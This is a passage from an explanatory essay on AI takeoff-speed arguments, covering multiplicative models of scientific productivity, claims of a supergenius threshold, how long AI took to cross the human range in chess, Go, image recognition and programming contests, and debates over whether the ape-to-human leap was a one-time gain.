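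Load matters to forecasts of AI, including Grace's, because it would make the gap between people a poor guide to further improvement. Replacing a faulty spark plug can greatly improve a car's performance, but once all the plugs work, replacing them again achieves nothing.

### How small advantages multiply

Small genetic effects add up to a bell curve of capability, but scientific output is far more unequal, so something between the two must widen the differences. William Shockley proposed an explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). Publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and writing it up. Shockley listed eight, and suggested that a scientist's output is proportional to their product. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all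 eight would then publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers. If the abilities added up instead, the better scientist would publish only 1.5 times as many.

To see what this does to a whole population, suppose that everyone is either ordinary or 50% better than ordinary at each ability, with even odds and no connection between the abilities. A group of 256 people would look like this:

| Abilities at which a person is better | Number of people | Output |
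|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 28 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 56 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 70 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 56 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 28 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 8 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 25.6 |

The number of people is symmetrical around the middle row, but output is not. The best person is 20.5 units above the middle, while the worst is 4.1 below it. Every additional ability raises output by the same 50%, so the first adds half a unit and the eighth adds 8.5. Someone who compared only the top few people with the average might mistakenly suspect a threshold.

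When output depends on many abilities that vary continuously, the logarithm of output is a sum of many small parts and so follows a bell curve. Output itself then follows a smooth, skewed curve called a log-normal distribution. The spread is wider if the abilities tend to occur together. Deary and colleagues note that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others. A correlation of 0.3 between Shockley's eight abilities would turn a twofold lead into a lead of about 3.4-fold.

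The total citations of Sinatra's physicists show the same kind of multiplication on a smaller scale. But luck and cumulative advantage can also produce a skewed distribution, so the skew does not prove that abilities multiply.

### The case for a threshold near the top

Multiplication explains why some scientists publish far more than others, but it less clearly explains how one person could solve problems that had defeated a whole field. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risks, makes this case with the example of Albert Einstein. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete quanta, explained the random motion of particles in a fluid and introduced special relativity. He later derived general relativity.

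According to the essay, Einstein was only a little better than other leading physicists at reasoning and seeing deep connections, but this was enough to let him solve problems they couldn't. His brain did not need three times as much training as a physics professor's. The essay concludes that an AI near Einstein's level could improve very suddenly, even if it wasn't redesigning itself. One suggested mechanism is a cascade in which new capabilities quickly become easy to learn.

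If ability follows a bell curve, the most able person in a billion leads the second most able by only about a sixth of a standard deviation on average, or 2.4 IQ points. In the population in the table, someone with that lead would produce about 10% more. If Einstein really achieved several times as much as the next most able physicist, this simple version of Shockley's model can't explain the gap.

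But nobody measured Einstein's ability separately from his discoveries, so we don't know that his lead was small. One commenter on the essay doubts that a bell curve describes ability at the extremes. Another points out that whoever is slightly ahead of everyone else will find a lot of undiscovered physics by getting there first. Einstein's many discoveries would then show that he was ahead of his rivals, not that there was a sudden increase in what a mind can do. Some rivals were also close. By 1905, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity.

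An unsolvable problem can also become solvable without any threshold. Suppose a solution takes 500 steps of reasoning, and one mistake ruins it. A physicist who gets 2% of steps wrong will succeed about once in 24,000 attempts. One who gets 1% wrong will succeed about once in 150, and one who gets 0.5% wrong about once in 12. The probability of success rises smoothly with accuracy, even though the problem seems to everyone else to go from impossible to possible.

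Commenters also discuss whether Einstein's advantage would carry over to machines even if it came from a small change in design. Evolution had little reason to make people good at abstract physics, so a minor adjustment to an ordinary brain might bring a large improvement. AI developers already tune their systems for abstract reasoning, so a lucky adjustment would improve them less. The essay considers a related possibility, that most people have traits that limit their intelligence but helped their ancestors reproduce, and that Einstein had unusually few of them. It calls this plausible but expresses doubt that it explains why he was so far ahead of others who also had few.

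### Looking for a bend in the curve

One way to test for a threshold is to plot achievement against ability, using a logarithmic scale for achievement so that equal distances represent equal ratios. If small advantages multiply, the plot should be a straight line or a gentle curve. If there is a threshold, the line should bend sharply at one point. The sharpness matters because IQ points have no natural size. Smoothly stretching the ability scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a corner.

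Psychologists have looked for a bend like this in creativity, but they expected it in the opposite direction. Their threshold hypothesis holds that intelligence helps people to be creative up to an IQ of about 120 and makes little difference above that. In *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013) tested 297 people and used the data to estimate where any bend occurred. The bend was at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas people produced, about 100 for producing two original ideas, and about 120 for producing many original ideas. They found no bend for real creative achievements.

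A threshold that moves whenever the measure changes probably comes from the measure. If a test requires only two original ideas, it stops distinguishing between people once most of them can produce two. In *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) used three methods to look for a threshold in samples of 456 and 438 people and found none.

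The supergenius argument would need a level of intelligence above which creativity suddenly increases. Neither team found one, and the studies of gifted children and Swedish earners don't show a sudden increase either.

None of this research covers people at Einstein's level. Only about one person in 740 is three standard deviations above average, so a sample of a few hundred may not include anyone that able. The essay's illustration compares people 5.4 and 6.4 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, these are one person in 30 million and one in 13 billion, too rare for anyone to assemble a sample. Errors in test scores would also make a sharp bend look gentle. The bend test therefore counts against a large threshold in the ordinary range, but can't rule one out at the very top.

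### Steep is not the same as discontinuous

Even a large gap between two people can't show that ability jumps. In the table, output rises from 1 to 25.6 in eight steps of 50% each. Output could instead stay at 1 for the first seven abilities and jump to 25.6 with the eighth. The gap between the first and last person is the same in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by looking at the people in between. In the ordinary human range there are people at every level, and nobody has found a jump.

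The gap between people can still show that effectiveness rises steeply with small changes in design. People with brains of almost the same size can differ several-fold in what they produce, and the more productive ones seem to differ genetically mostly in having slightly more helpful variants. But a jump in effectiveness would require two nearly identical designs to produce very different results, with no intermediate results possible.

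A steep curve can still lead to a discontinuity over time if developers climb it all at once. Suppose they improve one of Shockley's eight abilities by 50% each year. Output then grows by 50% a year, and every improvement is on trend. If they had instead followed that trend for a while and then improved all eight abilities in a single year, output would rise 26-fold that year. That would be eight years of progress in one, or a discontinuity of seven years. Ability and output have the same relationship in both cases, so we can't learn which to expect by comparing people.

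## Do similar human brains imply that AI will cross the human range quickly?

One influential argument is that AI will quickly cross the *human range*, the span of performance on a task from the weakest humans to the best. The reasoning is that the least and most able people have nearly the same brains, so an AI that matches the least able should soon match the most able.

### The village idiot and Einstein

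The picture behind this argument comes from Yudkowsky's May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. It places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a scale of all possible minds, which continues far to the right. In everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein because we only deal with other humans. Distance on Yudkowsky's scale represents differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may have had a few minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to engine tweaks.

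The essay doesn't estimate how long crossing the gap would take. An estimate requires the further premise that development time is roughly proportional to the distance between designs. This is plausible at first sight. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, while differences between individual people arise in every generation. Developers who had built a machine equal to the village idiot would already have solved nearly every problem involved in producing Einstein's brain. They would also have no reason to stop at Einstein's level. Humans evolved to hunt and to argue over how to share meat, and Yudkowsky compares doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely of Jello. A machine designed for physics should have room to go much further.

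The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that a dumb and a clever person "have nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). According to a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Bostrom concluded that AI would take much longer to get from mouse to man than from the average man to Einstein. Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with invented dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). In his example, an AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach that of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

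A reader's comment on the original essay at Overcoming Bias points out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so comparing lists of brain parts would put the mouse close to Einstein as well. We can't tell from shared parts which gaps are small in the sense that matters to an engineer.

### Why similar machines can be far apart for an engineer

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects the whole line of reasoning with the example of a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A hobbyist whose home-made car is still slower than all of them might conclude that it will be very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But a slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one, and repairing it takes an afternoon. Turning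 the first home-made car that can do two miles an hour into a rocket car would take more like two centuries.

The smartest humans may likewise be better copies of the same design, not better designs. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the performance of dead brains years ago, and nobody concluded from this that it would soon surpass living ones.

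This reply shows that similar brains don't imply a fast crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. Grace says that knowing more about why people differ could support a stronger conclusion. A machine that performs like the village idiot might be a weak design working as well as it can, like the hobbyist's car, or a strong design with a fault, like the broken rocket car. In the second case, the crossing would still be fast. Defenders of Yudkowsky's picture have noted that the best and the mediocre AI models of 2025 had much the same architecture and differed mainly in many small improvements, which looks a little like the difference between two people.

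Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, accepts that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny next to the gap between man and mouse, but denies that we can infer from this how long AI will take to cross each gap. Researchers know less about the thought processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those that everyone shares, because exceptional ones are much rarer. Running a machine faster doesn't supply the missing knowledge. If machine B is ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can in ten times the time.

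### Elo ratings

Since the argument predicts a duration, we can compare it with how long machines have actually taken. Chess is the best place to start because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If one player leads by *d* points, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

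where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

According to Stafford in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, a beginner at chess might have an Elo rating of around 1000 and a strong club player 1800. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated 2795 when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. Under the Elo formula, the club player would be expected to score about one point in 300 games against Kasparov.

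Elo is more informative than IQ because it predicts the odds of winning as well as rank. It still doesn't measure how hard it is to build a player. Going from 1000 to 1200 changes the odds as much as going from 2600 to 2800, but the first step might take a programmer a weekend and the second a decade.

### How long past crossings took

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That period runs from 1957, when a program seems to have played at a rating of about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the best human rating was 2851. The early figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The end date is also debatable. Counting to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 would give 40 years, but one match did not prove that Deep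 Blue was the stronger player overall.

AI Impacts made similar estimates for other tasks. The table also shows how long machines spent below human beginner level, because the argument is about whether that took longer than crossing the human range.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner level to about the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | about 5 years (1951 to 1956) | about 38 years (1956 to 1994) |
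| Chess | about 0 years (1957) | 49 years (1957 to 2006) |
| Go | under 19 years (from 1968) | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Recognising objects in photographs | over 14 years (before 1998 to 2012) | 3 years (2012 to 2015) |

If most of the progress needed to reach Einstein's level came before the village idiot's level, the middle column would have the larger numbers. It does so only for photographs. The first complete chess program already played about as well as a beginner, so all later work on chess has been within or above the human range.

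Some of these dates are based on weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) bases its date for beginner level partly on a report that IBM's shares rose by fifteen points when the company demonstrated Arthur Samuel's program to its shareholders. Another program, Chinook, became world champion in 1994 without beating the best human player, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew after six draws because he had cancer.

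The end date for Go depends on an inference from ratings. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but three games are too few to show which was better. In October its developers announced a version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020) reasons in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the new version was better than Ke Jie if the old one could beat him in more than 11% of games. By the Elo formula, a score of 89% corresponds to a lead of about 363 points. The end of the crossing was much faster than the average. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, by four games to one.

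In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) set the beginner level by having five people, including AI Impacts researchers, try the task. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. A program first beat the median in 2012, with 84.7% accuracy. The upper level was 94.9%, scored by the better of two people who had studied the categories, and a program passed it in 2015.

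AI crossed the human range for naming photographs in three years partly because that range is narrow. Hardly anyone practises the task, so the top of the range is what a diligent annotator can do, whereas the best chess player comes from many millions of competitors. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. If the chess range had ended at a strong club player instead of the world champion, programs would have taken about 23 years to cross it, going from 800 to 1800 points. That is less than half the time the full crossing took, but nearly eight times as long as for photographs.

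Two other tasks fall between these extremes. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* examines programs that check photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The first one, in 1996, found more cases than a typical specialist but gave false alarms for 16.5% of healthy eyes, compared with about 5% for specialists. Google's program matched a group of eight specialists in 2016. Johnson describes this as about ten years of progress, although the two dates are twenty years apart. This progress covers only the last part of the human range.

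None of these cases is a clean test of Yudkowsky's claim about brains. Even Einstein might have played at 800 in his first week of chess, and practice would account for much of the gap between him and a champion. AI Impacts allows that general intelligence might behave differently for this reason, and notes that most of its examples are board games. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took only two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best one in 2011, but AI Impacts suspects that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

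The chess record is stronger evidence against the idea that progress changes speed near the human level. Between 2006 and 2020 the best program's rating rose from 2902 to 3558, about 47 points a year, which is close to the earlier 43. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. As Yudkowsky would expect, programs did not slow down when they reached the level of the best human, but they had not sped through the human range before that either.

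### Explaining a wide human range

Alexander had found the village idiot argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he tried to reconcile the two. Grace suggested that people differ because of harmful mutations, but Alexander thought this did not resolve the main puzzle. Whatever makes people differ, the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

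The human brain may be a powerful machine, but perhaps most people can't use that power for chess. Slate Star Codex compares it to a $5,000 gaming computer that has been locked so that it only runs the game *Minecraft*. If the owner needs a calculator, she has to build one out of the game's blocks, and it will manage only a few operations a second however fast the computer is. A brain can guide a hand to a moving ball in a fraction of a second, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. On this view, poor chess players run a slow imitation of a chess computer, while masters have found a way to use more of the real hardware.

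This explanation fits the table fairly well. Brains evolved to see, so even an untrained person does it well and the human range starts high. They didn't evolve to play chess, so the range there starts near the bottom. Alexander's counterexample is driving, which uses the same natural skills of seeing and moving, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

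That suggested to him that cars might be far better than humans at some parts of driving, such as reacting quickly, and far worse at others, such as coping with ice. Their average ability would then fall within the human range even though no part of it was at a human level. He was surprised that such averages fall within the human range so often. A commenter suggested that this is because people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

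Alexander's last possibility is that the human range is enormous because humans are so far beyond other animals. On a scale where a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, an AI project that progressed steadily and reached the chimpanzee's level after five years would reach the village idiot's after twelve and a half and Einstein's after fifty. Humans could still all have much the same design, since whales also share a design and differ in size by far more than smaller animals do.

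Alexander thought this explained all the data, though he found it shocking. It is also alarming, because if evolution made humans so much more intelligent in so short a time, intelligence might be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. The photographs count somewhat against this explanation. If the human range were wide in every task, AI should have taken a long time to cross it there too. The idea of locked hardware correctly predicts that crossing times vary from task to task.

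### Newer crossings

Most crossings of the human range since 2020 have been quick. In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve puzzles under a time limit, and the website Codeforces rates them on a scale similar to Elo. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that its model GPT-4 had a rating of 392, below the fifth percentile of competitors. In December 2024 it announced o3, with a rating of about 2,700, higher than roughly 99.8% of competitors. That is a rise of about 2,300 points in 21 months, whereas chess programs took 49 years to gain 2,100. Points from different rating systems aren't interchangeable, but the difference in speed is far too large for that to explain it.

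In September 2025 an OpenAI system attempted the problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) world finals, where teams of university students compete. It solved all twelve, and the best human team solved eleven. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode had placed near the middle of the field on Codeforces in early 2022, by generating a huge number of candidate programs for each problem and discarding nearly all of them. Going from the middle to the top therefore took about three and a half years, and the full crossing must have taken longer. The crossing seems to have taken only two and a half years if we count from GPT-4, but GPT-4 wasn't the best AI programmer of its time.

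AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad improved just as fast, over a narrower range. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked from the problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit, and scored 35, enough for gold. Roughly one contestant in ten does that well, and a few that year scored higher than the models. Nearly everyone else would score zero, so these results cover only the top of the human range.

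AI has improved more slowly at forecasting world events. On ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best models in 2024 did about as well as the median member of the public. By October 2025, the best models did better than the public but still worse than the top human forecasters.

### Why some took decades and others about two years

Early chess programs worked mainly by looking ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further multiplies the number of positions by about 35. Programs skip most of these, but the growth is still exponential. As a commenter on Alexander's article explains, exponential growth in computing power therefore produced only a steady increase in how many moves ahead the programs could look. Human masters don't search as far, but they recognise at a glance which moves deserve attention. AlphaGo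 made its leap when it learned to do something similar.

Developers' resources also grew. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time. By 2016, a corporate laboratory had built AlphaGo, and the version that first drew attention used about 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 graphics chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading AI models has since grown roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, it rises 32-fold in two and a half years. If hardware in the chess era improved 100-fold per decade, the same increase would have taken about seven and a half years.

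Heavier spending can therefore explain part of the difference between 49 years and two and a half, but not most of it. Programming models also began with an advantage over early chess programs, which was training on an enormous amount of code and explanation that people had already written. And a computer can check whether a contest program works, so a model can practise on millions of problems without a person grading its answers. AI may improve more slowly on tasks that lack such material or checks. AI Impacts cites an expert's estimate that robots had come less than 1% of the way to human-level grasping in twenty years, though that estimate predates the recent growth in spending.

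These causes have little to do with how similar human brains are. A developer trying to predict the next crossing of the human range would learn more from how fast the inputs are growing, what data exists and whether a computer can mark the answers.

### Yudkowsky's reassessment

In 2025, someone on the social network X wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. He later clarified that he meant the time AI would take to go from apparently matching the village idiot to apparently matching Einstein. He had not changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein, which some readers had always taken to be the chart's main point.

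He also defended himself, writing that the crossing had so far taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He argued that AI had arguably only reached the village idiot's level in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, and that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the matter. Yudkowsky had put the odds of an AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, while Christiano had put them at 8%.

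The bet is modest evidence. If one person gave an event a 16% chance, another gave it 8%, and it happened, an observer should shift the odds between their views by a factor of two in favor of the first. The 7% figure supports the relative claim, that the human range is short compared with everything below it. Chess doesn't fit this pattern, since 49 years is 65% of 75.

Five years also isn't fast by the standard Yudkowsky set in his 2008 debate with Hanson, where he defined a fast increase in capability as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". But he was predicting what a self-improving machine would do at some point in AI's development. Models that human researchers improve year by year can't refute that prediction, though they do refute the simpler idea that once machines reach the bottom of the human range, they will reach the top before anyone has time to notice.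 Five years is long enough for a company to change its plans several times, but perhaps not for a legislature to pass a law and see it take effect.

### Does the crossing reflect the method or the distance?

Some of those who discussed the admission thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. They attributed the slow part of the crossing to the way language models learn, which is by predicting text that humans wrote. Text by ordinary people is easy to collect in vast quantities, so training quickly brings a model to roughly ordinary human performance. Text that records how the best people think is scarce, so each further gain takes new research. In their view, an AI that learned in some other way might still cross the human range quickly.

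This predicts that progress will slow as models approach the level of their data. Critics replied that they saw no slowdown, since the length of the tasks that models complete had kept growing at least as fast as before. Defenders answered that the right comparison is with a single training run, which takes a model from random settings to roughly human performance in months, whereas improving on that takes many research teams several years. Both descriptions are accurate, but an outside observer can learn how long AI takes to cross the human range only by comparing successive models, as the critics did, and not from the training of a single model.

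Another reply distinguishes intelligence from knowledge. A model has read far more than any person, so it can recall a method that a person would have to invent. Extensive knowledge can therefore make up for mediocre reasoning. Adding knowledge may improve results more slowly than adding intelligence would, which could explain why models have taken years to cross the human range. The main evidence is that people learn from much less data. A human novice improves more over 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does.

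That comparison may be unfair to the programs. They can easily generate more games by playing against themselves, so developers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer. Game-playing networks are also roughly a hundred times smaller than language models, which are perhaps ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain. Larger networks generally need fewer examples, so if size explains most of the gap, larger models could overcome this weakness without any new idea. Nobody has tested this directly by building a game-playing network the size of a human brain and limiting it to the number of games a human plays.

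### Uneven abilities and the missing crossing date

Both replies work only if we can say when a machine reached the village idiot's level. Current models have more knowledge of most subjects than any human and can solve olympiad problems, but on long or unfamiliar tasks they make mistakes that few employees would make. An average of these abilities depends on how each is weighted, so there is no single date on which AI enters or leaves the human range.

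Even in chess, the date when machines overtook humans depends on the measure. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but humans could still find positions that computers misjudged, and a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone. The Algorithmic Bridge puts the end of this period at about 2020, when human partners no longer contributed anything. A human analyst could therefore still be worth employing for about 23 years after a machine beat the champion.

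Performance also varies with test conditions. Google's eye-screening program matched specialists in 2016, but Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. A program can therefore cross the human range on one set of photographs but fall within it on photographs from another hospital.

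It isn't clear that AI has reached even the bottom of the human range for whole jobs. Someone could reasonably argue that no model yet works as independently as the weakest professionals in most fields, even if it does most of their individual tasks better. On that view, the crossing Yudkowsky described in 2008 hasn't started, so his prediction is untested. But the prediction would then be less useful as a warning than it seemed, because a system can match the best humans at programming contests, and begin to change the world through that skill, years before it would count as a "village idiot".

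## Was the advance from apes to humans a one-time gain?

People differ far more from chimpanzees than from one another. Chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts, while humans have landed on the Moon. If better brains produced that difference, a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees might make a similar leap in what it can achieve. But our ancestors may instead have crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once, in which case a smarter machine might not make a comparable gain.

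Yudkowsky rejects this second view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but he first builds it up through a chain of objections and replies.

### The threshold of communication

Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, which complicates the comparison between the two. If we credit part of the Moon landing to population size or writing, we can't also credit that part to individual brains. Yudkowsky compares this to an investment portfolio that returned 20% last year. The more of that return came from stocks, the less can have come from bonds.

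An obvious objection is that intelligence and communication depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

The reply is that speech and writing still changed how thinking accumulates, because discoveries can now outlast the people who made them. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, humans have already crossed it, and a larger brain or a better algorithm cannot repeat that gain.

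Yudkowsky answers that humans may have come only 1% of the way from passing on no knowledge to passing it on perfectly. People share knowledge slowly and lose much of it, whereas AIs could copy themselves and their skills exactly, like thousands of Einsteins who could read one another's minds. But the first 1% might matter more than the other 99%. For example, a thousand people who passed on a little of their thinking might outdo a hundred million who passed on none, but a thousand who passed on all of it might still lose to a hundred million ordinary people.

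Yudkowsky's last question is why, if speech was the great threshold, the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had. This is a fair challenge, but about three centuries separate Gutenberg's press from the first steam-powered factories, so it's unclear how much of the industrial revolution we should credit to printing.

Suppose each generation inherits a fixed share of the previous generation's knowledge, increases what it inherits by a quarter, and discovers one unit of knowledge from scratch.

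| Share of knowledge passed on | What happens to knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | stays at 1 unit |
| 40% | levels off at 2 units |
| 72% | levels off at 10 units |
| 79% | levels off at 80 units |
| 81% | keeps growing, and eventually doubles every 56 generations |
| 90% | keeps growing, and eventually doubles every 6 generations |
| 100% | keeps growing, and eventually doubles every 3 generations |

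At the 80% threshold, the quarter that each generation adds exactly replaces what it failed to inherit. A species can cross this threshold only once. But the doubling time gets shorter the further past it a species is, and a species that has only just crossed can still gain most of the possible speed. In this model the first 1% of communication achieves almost nothing, so Yudkowsky's imagined opponent would need a different model to support the claim that this first 1% matters most. The model also assumes that discoveries never get harder, which favours Yudkowsky.

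Treating all skills as equally easy to copy also makes the threshold look too sharp. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying gets more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten rounds of copying on average, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. A reader replied that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Different skills would therefore start to accumulate at different times, and the total would rise more gradually than any one of them.

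### The threshold of generality

Humans may also have crossed a threshold of generality. People can grasp concepts that chimpanzees apparently can't represent, such as the number 37. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no mind can be more general. Similarly, in computer science, any device that can simulate a universal Turing machine (a very simple imaginary computer with an endless tape) can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time.

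Yudkowsky finds the argument from universal computation much weaker than the argument from communication. Some people probably can't understand linear algebra. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate von Neumann's brain step by step with pencil and paper and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse would meet the same standard. Being able to simulate any computation therefore implies very little about which ideas a mind can use. Yudkowsky also sees the ability to rewrite one's own code to suit each new problem as an obvious further threshold.

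The best argument that humans crossed a final threshold is that human-level abstraction may be enough to understand every technology worth having. All the future technologies people have imagined seem to be within human understanding, but people are unlikely to have imagined technologies they couldn't understand.

Yudkowsky replies that every gain happens only once, in a sense, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but that this is no reason to expect inventions to stop at any particular point. He accepts that humans crossed thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over them, and doubts even more that there are no more ahead. This is a good reason to expect further gains, but a weaker reason to expect another as large as the one between apes and humans, since progress could continue for a long time in small steps.

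### What brain growth implies

Yudkowsky also argues from the size of the brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should give the same reproductive benefit whether it goes to the brain or the immune system. Otherwise natural selection would shift energy from one to the other.

Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with only 19% of the body's energy. If further thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Likewise, someone whose rooms are already bright enough will buy efficient light bulbs and pay a smaller bill. But if more light is still worth having, efficient bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The brains of human ancestors grew as their design improved, until they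 were around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns to larger brains, and to the extra thinking they allowed, can't have been falling sharply.

He also notes that the brain didn't have to grow a hundredfold. This counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. He doesn't derive a numerical curve from the evidence, because the brain's design and size changed together.

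The argument holds only if better design drove the growth, but easier access to energy could have done the same. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has estimated that an ape eating raw food would have to feed for more than nine hours a day to support a human body and a human number of neurons, and she argues that cooking removed this limit. If she is right, part of the growth came from a richer diet. Competition may also have contributed, because when the benefit of intelligence comes from outwitting neighbours, everyone's brain can keep growing even if each increase adds less to absolute ability than the one before.

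Brain growth has since stopped. Yudkowsky points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and that some people with unusually large heads are born without harming their mothers. He infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains, and accepts that the returns from larger brains may have levelled off.

### Better brains or better ways to spread ideas?

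Hanson (2011) argues in *Debating Yudkowsky* that culture produced the human advance and that no great improvement in the brain's design was needed. Chimpanzees have some culture, but he thinks it isn't enough, because culture brings only minor benefits until it has sufficient support. Language made human culture more precise and easier to carry from place to place. Free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for culture.

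Hanson's main evidence is about population growth. Whatever first set humans apart, he says, raised the rate at which the number who could live off the land grew, without immediately raising the number itself. Farming and industry also raised the growth rate, and Hanson thinks all three changes worked by spreading innovations further and faster. If that's right, any improvements in the brain must mainly have helped people to share ideas. But estimates of population before farming are very rough, so his claim about the first change is hard to check.

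Hanson also says the gap looks so extreme because chimpanzees couldn't copy humans. When farming and industry spread, latecomers could copy them and gain a great deal, but chimpanzees gained nothing from living alongside a species that had crossed the threshold. He doesn't think their failure to hold even simple jobs in human society shows a lack of intelligence, because few animal species have ever taken orders from people, even among those clever enough to understand them.

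Humans have achieved a great deal without any large change in their brains, which counts in Hanson's favour. *any rebuttals of christiano and ai impacts on takeoff speeds*, a discussion on LessWrong, separates a person's learning potential from their peak abilities. Prehistoric people may have had nearly the same potential as people today, but a modern adult can achieve far more in a world full of tools. Comparing chimpanzees with rocket engineers therefore combines the gap between chimpanzees and prehistoric people with the gap between prehistoric people and engineers, and the second gap is mostly cultural.

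### What natural selection favoured

Christiano, whom Ngo quotes at length, has a different explanation for why humans pulled ahead of other apes so abruptly. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three without natural selection favouring them. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to aid reproduction, selection could improve them quickly. Even then, much of the benefit went to groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing knowledge on.

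AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. Christiano expects them to pick up simple improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise much more steadily. AI Impacts similarly concludes that if someone had bred animals for human-like success all along, they would probably at some point have produced a human-like but somewhat less capable creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

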